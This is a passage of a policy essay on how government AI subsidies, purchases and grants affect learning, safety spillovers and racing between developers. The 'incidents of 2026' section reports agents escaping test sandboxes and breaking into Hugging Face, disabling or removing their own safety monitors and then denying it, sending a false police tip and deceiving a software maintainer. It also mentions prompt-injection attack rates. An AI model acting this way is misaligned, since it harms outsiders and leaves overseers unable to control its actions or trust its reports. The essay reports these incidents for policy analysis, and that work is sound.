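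Subsidies and learning strengthened each other. In the revised results, subsidies alone would have raised car sales by 28%, and learning alone by 95%. Together they raised sales by 204%, far more than the sum of the two. Extra sales gave suppliers experience, which lowered prices and brought more sales.

The benefits often went abroad. The next table uses figures from the January 2025 version. The net gain is what buyers and companies gained minus the cost of the subsidies, excluding environmental benefits, which were of a similar size.

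| Who paid the subsidies | Cost ($ billion) | Net gain worldwide ($ billion) | Share kept at home | Net gain at home ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13.1 | 16.5 | 49%, including Canada | 8.1 |
| European countries | 16.4 | 11.6 | 26% | 3.0 |
| China | 22.3 | 32.3 | 93% | 29.9 |

American cars used many Japanese and South Korean batteries, so those two countries received 34% of the gains from American subsidies. European buyers imported many of their cars, and most European subsidies were the same for every car, which Barwick and colleagues consider less effective than the American system of paying more for larger batteries. China imported few cars or batteries and kept almost all the gains from its subsidies. Without learning, those gains would have been only about a fifth as large.

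Little of the learning seems to have passed directly between competitors. A supplier learned only 4.4% as much from a battery made by a rival in the same country as from one it made itself, although the estimate is imprecise. The researchers couldn't measure learning between countries. Most of the benefit spread through lower prices. When CATL, China's largest supplier, gained experience, it kept 22% of the resulting benefit, and the rest went mainly to carmakers and drivers.

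A supplier that keeps less than a quarter of the benefit has too little incentive to expand early, which gives a government a reason to subsidise even if no technique leaks to a rival. Whether the same is true of AI depends on how much of their cost savings developers pass on to customers. While compute is scarce, developers may keep most of the savings, which would weaken this reason for a subsidy.

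China also controlled where the learning took place. From January 2016 to June 2019, a buyer could get a subsidy only if the car's battery came from an approved supplier, and all the approved suppliers were Chinese. In 2014, a battery cost Chinese suppliers about $750 per kilowatt-hour of capacity, compared with $650 for South Korean suppliers and $550 for Japanese ones. The Chinese suppliers caught up with the South Koreans by 2018 and with the Japanese by 2020.

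Barwick and colleagues estimate that the whitelist raised Chinese suppliers' sales by 24% and their profits by nearly $3.2 billion, and cost Chinese consumers $0.8 billion. They put other countries' losses at about $5.9 billion in the first version of the paper, and at $7.6 billion in the revised results that Stanford SCCEI reports. If China had introduced the policy five years later, it would have lost too, because foreign suppliers would have been further ahead and there would have been less left to learn.

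A government could copy the whitelist by subsidising AI services only if they run on a domestic model. But the whitelist worked when China was the world's largest market for electric cars, its suppliers were close enough to catch up, and costs were still falling steeply as producers gained experience. South Korea and most European countries don't have a home market of that size for AI. Their developers might still learn from domestic customers, but those customers would have to use a weaker model in the meantime.

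Customers can also switch AI developers more easily than carmakers can switch battery suppliers. Only 4.3% of electric car models changed their battery supplier, because carmakers design each car around its battery. A software company can often switch to a different AI model within days, though it then has to test the results. A subsidy that wins customers for a domestic AI model may therefore give its developer less lasting experience than battery subsidies gave battery makers.

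In factories, engineers learn to waste less material by adjusting hundreds of settings. A large American battery factory that Tesla and Panasonic opened in 2017 threw away 80–90% of its output at first and took years to cut this to 15%. AI differs from batteries here, as it does from chips, because copying a finished model involves no such waste. The battery results support subsidies for users when suppliers learn from that use, but the 9.2% is not an estimate for AI.

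### Facial recognition: data that comes with a contract

China's facial recognition industry is the only one of the four that sells AI. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) examines what happened after companies won contracts from the police and other public security agencies. These agencies own large networks of street cameras, and a company that processes their video can gain access to far more images of faces than it could collect itself. One contract in Heilongjiang province, for example, required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million images of faces.

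The researchers identified 7,837 facial recognition companies, searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and found that 1,095 of the companies had won contracts. To measure later innovation, they counted the software products that companies registered with the Chinese government and used a machine learning model to sort the products by intended customer. A system for tracking shoppers would count as commercial software, and one for monitoring traffic as government software.

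Beraja and colleagues compared two kinds of public security contract. They called a contract data-rich if the agency was in an area with more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and data-scarce if the area had fewer. Comparing companies with and without contracts would have been misleading, because winners may already be better companies, and a contract also brings money, reputation and political connections.

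Suppose, using invented figures, that winners of data-rich contracts went from 3 commercial products in the three years before the contract to 8 in the three years after, while winners of data-scarce contracts went from 3 to 6. Both groups received money and recognition from a public security agency, so the difference of 2 between their increases is a better estimate of what the extra data added than the full increase of 5. The actual method also accounts for lasting differences between companies and industry-wide changes over time.

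Beraja and colleagues found that a data-rich contract led to about 2 more commercial products over three years than a data-scarce one. Companies with data-rich contracts also produced more government software, so work for the state did not simply take engineers away from commercial projects. The two groups released software at similar rates before the contracts, which makes it less likely that the agencies with more cameras had chosen faster-growing companies.

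Companies could benefit by using the data, or an algorithm trained on it, in a commercial product, or by learning how to manage very large collections of data. The researchers found that companies with data-rich contracts did write more software for storing and transmitting data. But their main result barely changed when they allowed for differences in how much companies could benefit from such software, so access to the data itself probably mattered.

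The evidence has some weaknesses. A count of registered products is a poor measure of their quality or profits, although companies with more products also tended to have a higher market value. The number of cameras indicates how much data an agency could collect, but not how much it gave to a company or allowed it to reuse. The sorting model identified the intended customer correctly in only about 72% of test cases. Data-rich contracts increased both government and commercial software, so mistaking some government software for commercial software could have exaggerated the effect on commercial software. The researchers tried to avoid this by counting a product as commercial only when its description clearly said so.

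In this case the purchase was effective mainly because it came with video. The study compares one kind of purchase with another, so it doesn't show whether a research grant of the same size would have achieved more. A grant that included the same video might have worked just as well. Chinese companies could also receive other subsidies, whether or not they won a contract.

The extra products came from the companies that won the contracts, so at least some of the learning stayed with them. The study doesn't measure what competitors learned. Restricted access to police video probably made it harder for rivals to catch up. Publishing the video could have spread the benefit further, but it would also have exposed the people in it to much more harm. Even with restricted access, a government that used this approach would have to consider their loss of privacy, which a count of new products doesn't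 include.

The result applies only partly to general-purpose models. Police cameras record exactly the data that facial recognition needs, and private companies have no close substitute. A language model learns from trillions of words of text and code, most of which developers can get without a government contract. One ministry's records would add little unless they cover something scarce elsewhere, such as the full course of patients' treatment over many years.

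The effect of a purchase also depends on the contract's terms. Under the American rules on agency data described earlier, a developer usually gets revenue and some experience with the product, but not the government data that made the difference in China. The Chinese results are therefore a better guide to what a health service might achieve by letting a developer train a specialised medical model on its records than to the effect of buying a chatbot for civil servants.

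## Which spillovers matter for safety?

The Chinese companies that won police contracts kept at least some of what they learned from the work. That would suit a state that wants profits at home. But some knowledge makes AI safer when competitors have it too, so a state that cares about safety also needs to know what the companies are keeping.

Four spillovers matter for safety. Rivals can learn from a developer how to build more capable models, how to make models safer, and how models fail. A developer's model can also harm people who have no dealings with the developer.

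### What spills over

Capability knowledge can reach rivals through papers, staff moves, imitation of a model's answers, released weights and theft. A rival that reads a paper still needs chips, data and skilled staff to use the method, while one that obtains the weights has the finished model. The original developer can't take those weights back or fix a fault in every copy.

Rivals can gain the capability without the safeguards. In December 2026 the startup Gray Swan published tests of how often attackers could take over a model by hiding instructions in material it reads. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against an open-weight model from Nvidia. These two results are extremes, but open-weight models were generally more vulnerable.

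Spreading capability knowledge could also have the benefit of slowing developers down. In Gan's model (*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, 2026), this happens if all developers publish their capability findings at once, because none can then get ahead. Gan notes that real releases come with a lag and also reach foreign rivals.

Safety methods include ways to monitor what an AI agent is doing and to train it to stop when it can't complete a task. A developer may lose little if a competitor copies them. But an agent that stops in this way also saves customers time, so a developer may keep that training method secret for commercial reasons.

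Sharing evidence about failures is expensive for developers. Suppose publishing a failure would cost a developer $5 million in lawsuits and lost sales, and would cut the chance of a serious accident at a rival by one percentage point. The accident would cost the first developer $100 million through lost trust in AI, and everyone else $10 billion. The developer wouldn't publish, because it would spend $5 million to avoid an expected loss of $1 million, even though publishing would save everyone else an expected $100 million.

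The same gap affects how fast a developer moves. If moving faster adds a one in 1,000 chance of an accident that costs $1 trillion, the expected harm is $1 billion. But a developer worth $100 billion can lose at most a tenth of the cost, so it takes account of at most $100 million of the expected harm. Gan calls the added risk that falls on others the hazard externality.

### How each kind of support affects them

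The ministry can choose the topic of a research grant. It can pay for safety research and require the developer to publish it, or pay for capability research and let the developer keep the results. The ministry can also ask grant recipients what went wrong, though a developer that hopes for another grant has a reason to leave out the most embarrassing failures.

Governments can give public compute to outside researchers as well as developers, which lets people with no stake in a model test it. Operators can also set conditions for access. EuroHPC JU already asks its users for a final report, and could ask them to include any failures. But these experiments run on public computers, so an agent that escapes from a test reaches those computers first.

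A service contract produces evidence about how a model behaves in ordinary work. Civil servants, who don't work for the developer, may notice faults that no researcher thought to test for. But AI contracts are often confidential, and an agency that reports a fault has to admit that it relied on a faulty tool. If the agency runs a private copy of the model, the developer may never hear about the fault, and thieves have one more place to steal the weights from.

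The entries in this table are reasoning, not findings from studies.

| Spillover | Research grant | Public compute | Service contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability knowledge | Spreads if the grant funds capability research and requires publication | Spreads if users have to publish methods or release weights | Mostly stays with the developer, though customers can imitate the model's answers |
| Safety methods | Spread if the grant funds them and requires publication | Spread if safety researchers get computing time and publish | The developer improves what customers notice and can keep the method |
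| Evidence about failures | Comes from tests, and reaches others only if the grant requires it | Comes from larger tests, including tests by outsiders | Comes from use, and both parties have reasons to keep it quiet |
| Harm to outsiders | Small at first, unless an agent escapes a test or the developer releases the weights | Similar, but public computers are exposed first | Begins with the first users and grows with use |

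The main safety argument against relying on purchases follows from the last column. When a government supports AI by buying it, which developers succeed depends on what they learn from customers. Much of that knowledge stays inside the company, which suits a state that wants to beat foreign competitors. But knowledge about failures stays there too, unless a reporting rule or contract term requires the company to disclose it.

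This argument assumes that people discover failures mainly through use, and that grants would do more to spread knowledge of those failures. The incidents of 2026 allow a rough check of both assumptions.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security weaknesses. The agents escaped their isolated computers, took over parts of OpenAI's research systems, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main cause was a research model that it used only internally.

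Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not discover that its agents were responsible until 20 July, and it announced this a day later.

The table also includes incidents from the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), and TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*.

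| What happened | Where it arose | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, July | Internal security tests | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, then OpenAI named its agents |
| An Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete applications on a real US visa website, May and August | Testing | Anthropic disclosed it in October |
| An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, July | An exercise on randomly chosen websites | Anthropic noticed in late September and disclosed it in October |
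| An Anthropic model tried to deceive a real software maintainer, summer | A test by the UK AI Security Institute | Anthropic disclosed it in October |
| Agents tried to break into a Canadian government website, May and June | Unknown | Transluce, an outside research lab, reported it in September |
| OpenAI agents switched off or weakened safety monitors, October | Coding work for OpenAI's own staff | OpenAI published a report |

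Four of the six failures arose in tests or exercises, and only the last clearly arose in use. This shows that a developer can discover serious failures without a government contract or any customers. It doesn't show that testing is more dangerous than use, because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they could do, and failures in customers' offices may go unreported.

OpenAI also learned from the tests about why agents misbehave. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the security test. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had set up without authorisation. OpenAI concluded that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, and tried riskier methods the longer they worked. Any developer that tests agents on very hard problems can use that finding.

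OpenAI learned less from the incidents in its staff's coding work. One agent was told not to send messages on the workplace chat system and took this as permission to switch off safety alerts. Another removed its own monitor while copying code, then denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. Still, these failures appeared during ordinary tasks, so a test of hacking skill might have missed them.

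A developer's own staff can therefore provide some of the evidence that a public purchase would by using the system themselves, but not all of it, because programmers notice different faults than nurses or benefit officers do.

### What developers shared

OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face incident on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research organisations, published their own investigation of the agents' behaviour the same day. The first disclosure prompted other developers to look for similar problems. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that these searches quickly identified incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. This is good evidence that knowledge about failures is useful to competitors.

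Such detailed reports are unusual. Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security products, counted 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Most may be trivial, but outsiders can't tell without more disclosure.

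Publishing a lesson doesn't ensure that others apply it. In October the testing company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents tried to get answers from the live website of the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, both organisations published accounts of the failure, though no regulator required it. Neely thinks each was more open because it knew the other would publish too.

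Hugging Face may have had a similar effect on OpenAI. An outsider that has been harmed can publish what it knows, and Fortune reports that Hugging Face published its own technical account. A government agency with a service contract is also a witness, but it may have agreed to keep what it knows confidential.

On this evidence, governments' choice to buy AI instead of funding research is not the main reason failures stay secret. Developers were slow to notice or disclose failures in their own tests, where no customer was involved. A grant for those tests would not have made the results public unless it required developers to release them. Critics of government purchases are right that knowledge about failures doesn't spread by itself, but that is also true when governments fund research.

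### Rules for reporting incidents

Existing rules did little to spread the lessons of the Hugging Face incident. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that state officials said the incident did not meet California's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the industry.

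No US federal law requires developers to report safety incidents, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. In September 2026 several American companies signed a White House accord that commits them to find and fix safety problems, but it doesn't require them to notify regulators and sets no deadlines. The United States and China have also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, but each government can report little unless its own companies share the information with it.

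In October a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Soon afterwards, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance. Hoefer explains that it defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected.

The guidance also covers near misses, events that could easily have become incidents. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, an OpenAI team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant. Mandatory reporting of near misses, which GovAI recommends, might have brought the information to somebody who did, and could have warned other developers.

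A candid report can be used against the company that writes it. It may show what engineers knew and when, which helps a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as another developer. GovAI therefore suggests trying "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage early and candid reports. Governments would have to limit this protection carefully, or companies could use it to avoid paying for harm they caused.

Somebody also has to read the reports and check their claims. Delo puts the yearly budget of the main US agency for testing AI at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. The US budget is less than a tenth of the maximum value of one of the 2025 defence agreements. More money for public testing would directly support learning about failures, and the government could decide what to publish.

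### Does wide use reveal faults sooner?

Supporters of rapid adoption argue that society can't learn about many harms until people use AI. This would favour public purchases, which increase use. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) gives the argument a formal basis.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) finds that society should adopt a risky technology gradually while it learns about the risks. In the paper's model, learning takes time but doesn't depend on how many people use the technology. Gans, responding to the paper, calls this lab learning and doubts that it works for harms that depend on how people react. A laboratory can test whether an AI tutor gives correct answers, for example, but not how schools and students will change once everyone has one.

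The model in Gans's 2024 draft has two periods and a planner who decides how widely to adopt AI in each. Suppose that in each period full adoption brings a benefit of 1 and, if AI turns out to be harmful, causes damage of 4. Suppose also that the planner values the second period at 90% of the first. If nobody learns anything, the planner should adopt AI only when the chance of harm is below 25%.

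Now suppose that using AI can reveal whether it is harmful. If it is, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the rate of adoption, so full adoption always reveals the harm. With a 30% chance of harm, full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period (1 − 0.3 × 4). But there is a 70% chance that AI proves safe and brings a benefit of 1 in the second period, which gives an expected benefit worth 0.63 today. If AI proves harmful, the planner withdraws it. The expected gain over both periods is 0.43.

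The next table gives the best rate of adoption in the first period. (Some of the solutions printed in the draft contain algebra slips, so these figures are calculated from its payoffs.)

| Chance that AI is harmful | Nobody learns | Use reveals harm, and the planner can withdraw AI | Use reveals harm, but the planner can't withdraw AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Full | Full | 69% |
| 28% | None | Full | 42% |
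| 35% | None | Full | None |
| 45% | None | None | None |

If the planner can withdraw AI, learning from use justifies full adoption up to a 39% chance of harm. If it can't, learning makes an optimistic planner more cautious, because it may be unable to undo the adoption. A moderately pessimistic planner should still try AI on a limited scale. Gans has called for small experiments that find harms early enough to limit the damage, according to Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*.

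Some purchases are safer than some research grants in that they are easier to reverse. An agency can stop using a cloud service when it discovers a fault, but nobody can withdraw a grant-funded open-weight model after its release.

### When the harm is severe

The main reply to Gans is that letting a fault harm people is too damaging a way to expose it if the harm is severe. In his formula, if the damage is 1,000 times the benefit instead of four times, learning raises the acceptable chance of harm only from 0.1% to 0.19%. With two periods, learning from use can never double that chance. Over more periods the knowledge would be worth more, provided society survives the first one in good condition.

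Gans is mostly concerned with misinformation, lost jobs and weaker cybersecurity, not catastrophes. A government can often correct its policy after a bad start when dealing with the harms Gans describes. Agents that break into other companies' systems are a harder case, because withdrawing the model afterwards doesn't undo the break-in. The 2026 incidents also make it harder to separate the laboratory from the real world, since several tests harmed or disturbed outsiders.

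His model also assumes that the planner sees every harm that use reveals. In practice, the developer or customer may see it first and not report it. If we extend the example so that only half of the discoveries reach the planner, the acceptable chance of harm falls from 39% to 30%. If none do, it falls to 25%, the same as if nobody had learned anything. The case for learning through wide use therefore depends on incident reporting.

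Even a planner that learns of a harm needs an alternative to switch to. Gans warns that by the time harms appear, developers may be too committed to one type of AI to switch. He cites nuclear power, where military needs shaped early reactor choices and made safer or more efficient designs harder to adopt later. His suggestion of public funding for types of AI that the market neglects is a safety argument for research grants.

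### Limits on speed

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by doing, which comes from use, with learning by waiting, which takes time.

The number of claims and the time needed to discover mistakes both matter when a government uses an AI agent to decide benefit claims. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses one claim in 5,000, and staff can recognise the mistake only when an appeal succeeds six months later. In that time, the agent would probably make about one mistake at 1,000 claims a month and about 120 at 100,000 a month. Handling more claims makes the fault more likely to show up, but the first appeal would still take six months.

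In each period of Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, one developer decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can't scale back down. The developer knows at least as much about the dangers as the government. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, either because others suffer part of the harm or because it gets an unusually large share of the gains.

The proposed solution is a cap that changes as evidence arrives. The government works out how far it would scale up the technology itself, given what it knows, and forbids the developer to go further. The developer can go more slowly, but would do so only if it expected to learn something important by waiting or had already learned something bad. Because the developer is more willing to take risks than society is, its caution in those cases also benefits society.

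Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy, including a tax, gives society a better result in the worst case, whatever the developer privately learns and however much it likes risk (within the limits of the model). If the number of possible scales is finite, the policy is also the only one that both has this guarantee and never gives the government a reason to abandon it later. That is useful because governments often can't commit to a policy years ahead, as Leahy and Neary's work on subsidies showed.

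The cap depends on what the government knows, so better incident reports would let the government set a better cap. The government could allow faster growth when reports are reassuring and stop growth when they are not. Waiting can also give researchers time to reduce the danger. An adaptive cap is still the best policy when Koh and Sanguanmoo account for this.

Purchases and research support would have different effects under such a cap. A large purchase gives a developer a reason to expand up to the limit and produces evidence from use. A grant for testing or safety research makes the wait more useful. A grant for capability research does neither directly, and may bring the developer to the limit sooner, because scale in the model includes development as well as deployment.

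Koh and Sanguanmoo leave it to public debate to decide where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. Their June 2026 version describes the 2023 call for a pause in AI development as premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the following month. Their model has only one developer, so it doesn't show what would happen if one country set a cap while developers elsewhere continued to expand.

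## Does state support make developers race?

A developer with rivals has to decide how much compute to use for getting ahead and how much for making its models safe. State support can change that decision, even if the grant or contract has no safety terms, because it affects what compute costs and what the leader can expect to win. Most of the evidence comes from economic models of a race, and each result depends on a few untested assumptions.

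### Cheaper compute for everyone

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize unless a disaster happens, in which case nobody does and every developer suffers a loss. Performance (p) and safety (s) are

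p = B × X_p^β and s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ).

X_p and X_s are the compute spent on each, A and B set how productive that compute is, and α and β measure how fast the results grow as compute increases. θ measures how much harder it gets to make a model safe as it becomes more capable. Safety, s, is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so an s of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one.

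Suppose α and β are both 0.5, s is 9, and cheaper compute lets the developer use four times as much for both safety work and capability. If θ is 0.5, s rises to 12.7 and the chance of avoiding a disaster rises to nearly 93%. If θ is 1.5, s falls to 6.4 and the chance falls to 86%, because the extra capability creates more danger than the extra safety work removes.

In this example the developer doesn't change how it divides its compute. When Jensen and colleagues let identical developers choose the division themselves, they found the same dividing line. Cheaper compute improves safety only if θ is below α/β, which is 1 here. (They checked this and their other results by solving the model for many different values, not by proving them.)

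Nobody knows which case applies to frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found helpfulness and harmlessness improved similarly as language models grew. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 suggest that capability also brings new dangers, but a single incident can't show how fast the cost of safety rises. So even cheap compute for all developers could make AI either safer or more dangerous.

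### Support for one developer

A government can also subsidize a single developer. In the model, a large enough subsidy makes a disaster as unlikely as the government wants. The developer's rivals can hardly compete, so it can win without rushing and spend its cheap compute on safety. This works only if rivals are the developer's sole reason to hurry. A developer that wants advanced AI sooner for its own sake would still rush.

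A smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely, because it speeds up the recipient without making its rivals drop out. None of the programmes described earlier is nearly large enough to make OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek drop out, so the results for smaller subsidies are more relevant.

Suppose one developer gets twice as much performance as its rival from the same compute, and the government can halve the price of compute for either of them. If capability makes safety much harder, helping the stronger developer is safer than helping the weaker one, because it widens the lead and reduces the pressure on the leader instead of making the race closer. But when the conflict between capability and safety is severe, subsidising neither is safest.

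If there is little conflict, both developers invest in safety, and a wider gap between them mainly leads the weaker one to invest less in it. The government should then help the weaker developer if either of them could cause a disaster. If only the winner's model could cause one, helping the stronger developer is better unless capability makes safety much easier to achieve (θ below −1).

Programmes that help a weaker developer catch up, such as South Korea's, might reduce safety by making the leading developers race. This argument would apply only if a programme brought a developer close enough to worry the leaders, which South Korea's had not done by 2026.

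In the model, helping the more safety-minded developer is the better choice only in some cases. Suppose one developer thinks safety is hard to achieve and its rival thinks it is easy. If they disagree strongly enough and only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to help the worried developer. If that developer is only slightly more worried than its rival, helping it often makes a disaster more likely. If either developer can cause a disaster, even a strong disagreement doesn't guarantee that helping the worried one is better.

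The result can also reverse if the developers agree on how hard safety is but one thinks a disaster would be worse. Subsidizing the more worried developer makes its rival cut corners to keep up, and the subsidized developer may not be able to make up for the added danger. Subsidizing the less worried developer gives it a lead and some room for safety, while its rival remains fairly careful. This is the safer choice under many of the values that Jensen and colleagues tried.

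There is some experimental evidence that developers would respond to pressure in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a short, simplified race, and those who fell behind tended to make less safe choices. The researchers found this pattern in exploratory analysis, not by testing a preregistered prediction. Unsafe choices in the game put only the player at risk, whereas a real developer can endanger everyone.

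### The contest for the prize

Jensen and colleagues' model leaves out time, so it can't show how much racing speeds developers up. Gan's model can show this because it follows three equal developers from the point when AI can automate machine learning engineering to the point when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its compute, which doubles every six months, among capability research, safety research and serving customers.

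Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. A developer that slows down therefore has more of this knowledge when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer exposed to the dangers of its existing models.

In the main scenario, each of three developers puts 5% of its compute into safety, chooses how much to put into capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers. When they race, they put half of their compute into capability research, and the period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three had to follow the research share that maximised their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months, with about a 6% chance of catastrophe.

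The difference comes from what each developer gains and loses by waiting. If all three racing developers waited one more month, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe would rise by about 8.25%, for example from 25% to 27%. If only one waited, the chance would rise by a third as much, or 2.75%. Waiting would lower that developer's expected payoff by 0.25% because its profits would come later, and by another 2.5% because a rival would be more likely to win commercial leadership. The gain and the loss cancel out, so the developer has no reason to slow down.

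When all three developers follow a common rule, waiting doesn't change anyone's chance of winning. Together they gain 8.25% and lose 0.25%, so they keep slowing down until the gain from another month falls to 0.25%.

Two forces therefore speed up the race. One is the contest for the prize. The other is the hazard externality, which in this model covers only the risk that a developer adds for the other two. The next table removes each force in turn. (The 37 months come from Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

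| Case | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the risk it adds, but still competes for the prize | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed, but each counts a third of the risk it adds | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
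| Common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it second, after the hazard externality, closes only 39%, because the two strengthen each other. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in this scenario.

These numbers are a scenario's assumptions and the results calculated from them, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half of their compute on capability research, then calculates how strong the contest must be to make them do so. The model is therefore not independent evidence that the contest is strong.

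If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44%, and the hazard externality accounts for more than half. If the chance is below about 12%, developers would exceed the assumed 50% speed even without a contest, so no contest could lead them to choose it.

### More developers or fewer

A government that pays for a new national developer may add a competitor to the race. In Gan's scenario, two developers would put 11% of their compute into capability research and take about 28 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four developers would put in 95% and take under 15 months, with an 81% chance of catastrophe. With each additional rival, a developer loses more by waiting and takes into account a smaller share of the risk it adds.

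This assumes that total risk stays the same when more developers do the same research. If each developer instead adds its own fixed amount of risk, competition doesn't always make them race harder. Total risk still rises with each added developer in the cases Gan calculated, which cover up to five developers.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. They model companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. The companies share a fixed pool of resources, whereas each of Gan's developers has its own. In this model, dividing the pool among more companies moves resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to lead to catastrophe.

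Giving every company more resources also makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on risk depends on how many companies there are. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the researchers work, extra resources may improve safety when there are only a few companies, because they can then work on both speed and safety. The effect reverses once there are so many companies that achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. They race anyway, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part.

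One possible policy is therefore to limit the number of competitors before supporting those that remain, but this would reduce the competition that keeps prices down for public buyers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project can help, even though it adds a competitor, because it offers a safer route to AGI and can encourage private companies to be more careful. A new state-backed developer might therefore reduce risk if it puts safety first, but probably not if it aims to match the leaders as fast as possible.

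### Slowing down together

A government that persuades only its own developer to slow down reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. In Gan's scenario, one developer cuts its research share to 0.06%, and the other two respond by cutting theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the same limit would bring if it applied to all three.

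Rivals slow down in response to a small change only if the prize is large compared with what every developer keeps whether or not it wins. If the prize is comparatively small, they speed up.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two developers would hold back without a government rule. In their model, safety advances at a steady pace, and danger arises only when the leading AI system gets ahead of it. Each developer earns more as its own system improves and less as its rival's does, and each can observe the other and respond.

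Suppose two developers' profits each grow by about 20% a year if both race at full speed, but safety can keep up with only half that speed. If both slow to that pace, their profits grow by 10% a year and there is no danger. If the risk of disaster from racing is the same every year, racing together pays better unless that risk is at least about 10% a year. If safety could keep up with three quarters of full speed, the threshold would be 5%.

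Public money for safety research could slow a race by speeding up safety progress, which makes holding back a smaller sacrifice. But for this to work, each developer must also expect the other to hold back. When risk is low, a race is the only stable outcome of the kind that Fudenberg and Koh mainly study, and when risk is high, a race can't last. At intermediate risk, developers may either race or hold back, and even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out a race.

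Secrecy makes restraint harder. A developer that can hide its progress until it releases an AI system can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more to gain from abandoning restraint. In the model, developers care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. If they also counted the harm to everyone else, restraint would be easier to sustain.

### Sharing findings

In Gan's model, developers slow down if they all publish their capability findings at once. Suppose one of three developers does enough extra research to finish three days sooner. If it keeps its findings secret, it gains three days on its rivals. If all three publish everything at once, the same research lets each of them finish one day sooner, and nobody gets ahead. The added risk is the same in both cases, but a developer that shares speeds up only a third as much.

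This removes both the contest and the hazard externality, so each developer has the same reason to slow down as it would under the common rule, even though no rule limits its research.

The result depends on developers sharing all their research immediately. A delay gives the publishing developer a lead, and in Gan's scenario a three-month lead multiplies its odds against each rival by about 1.25. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by three months in 2025. Any research that developers keep private also brings back part of the contest.

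If a grant requires only one developer to publish its capability findings, rivals can use them and keep their own secret. The rivals may then get faster while the race continues, so such a grant is not a partial version of this remedy. Publishing safety findings can help whether or not it slows anyone down.

### Contracts now and contracts later

None of these models includes government contracts, so this part is inference. A purchase today rewards a developer for serving customers, and chips that serve customers can't do research at the same time. In Gan's scenario, if every developer moved five percentage points of its compute from research to serving customers, the period would last about 18.6 months instead of 18. Halving the research share would add only about four months, because compute keeps growing, so later research has more of it.

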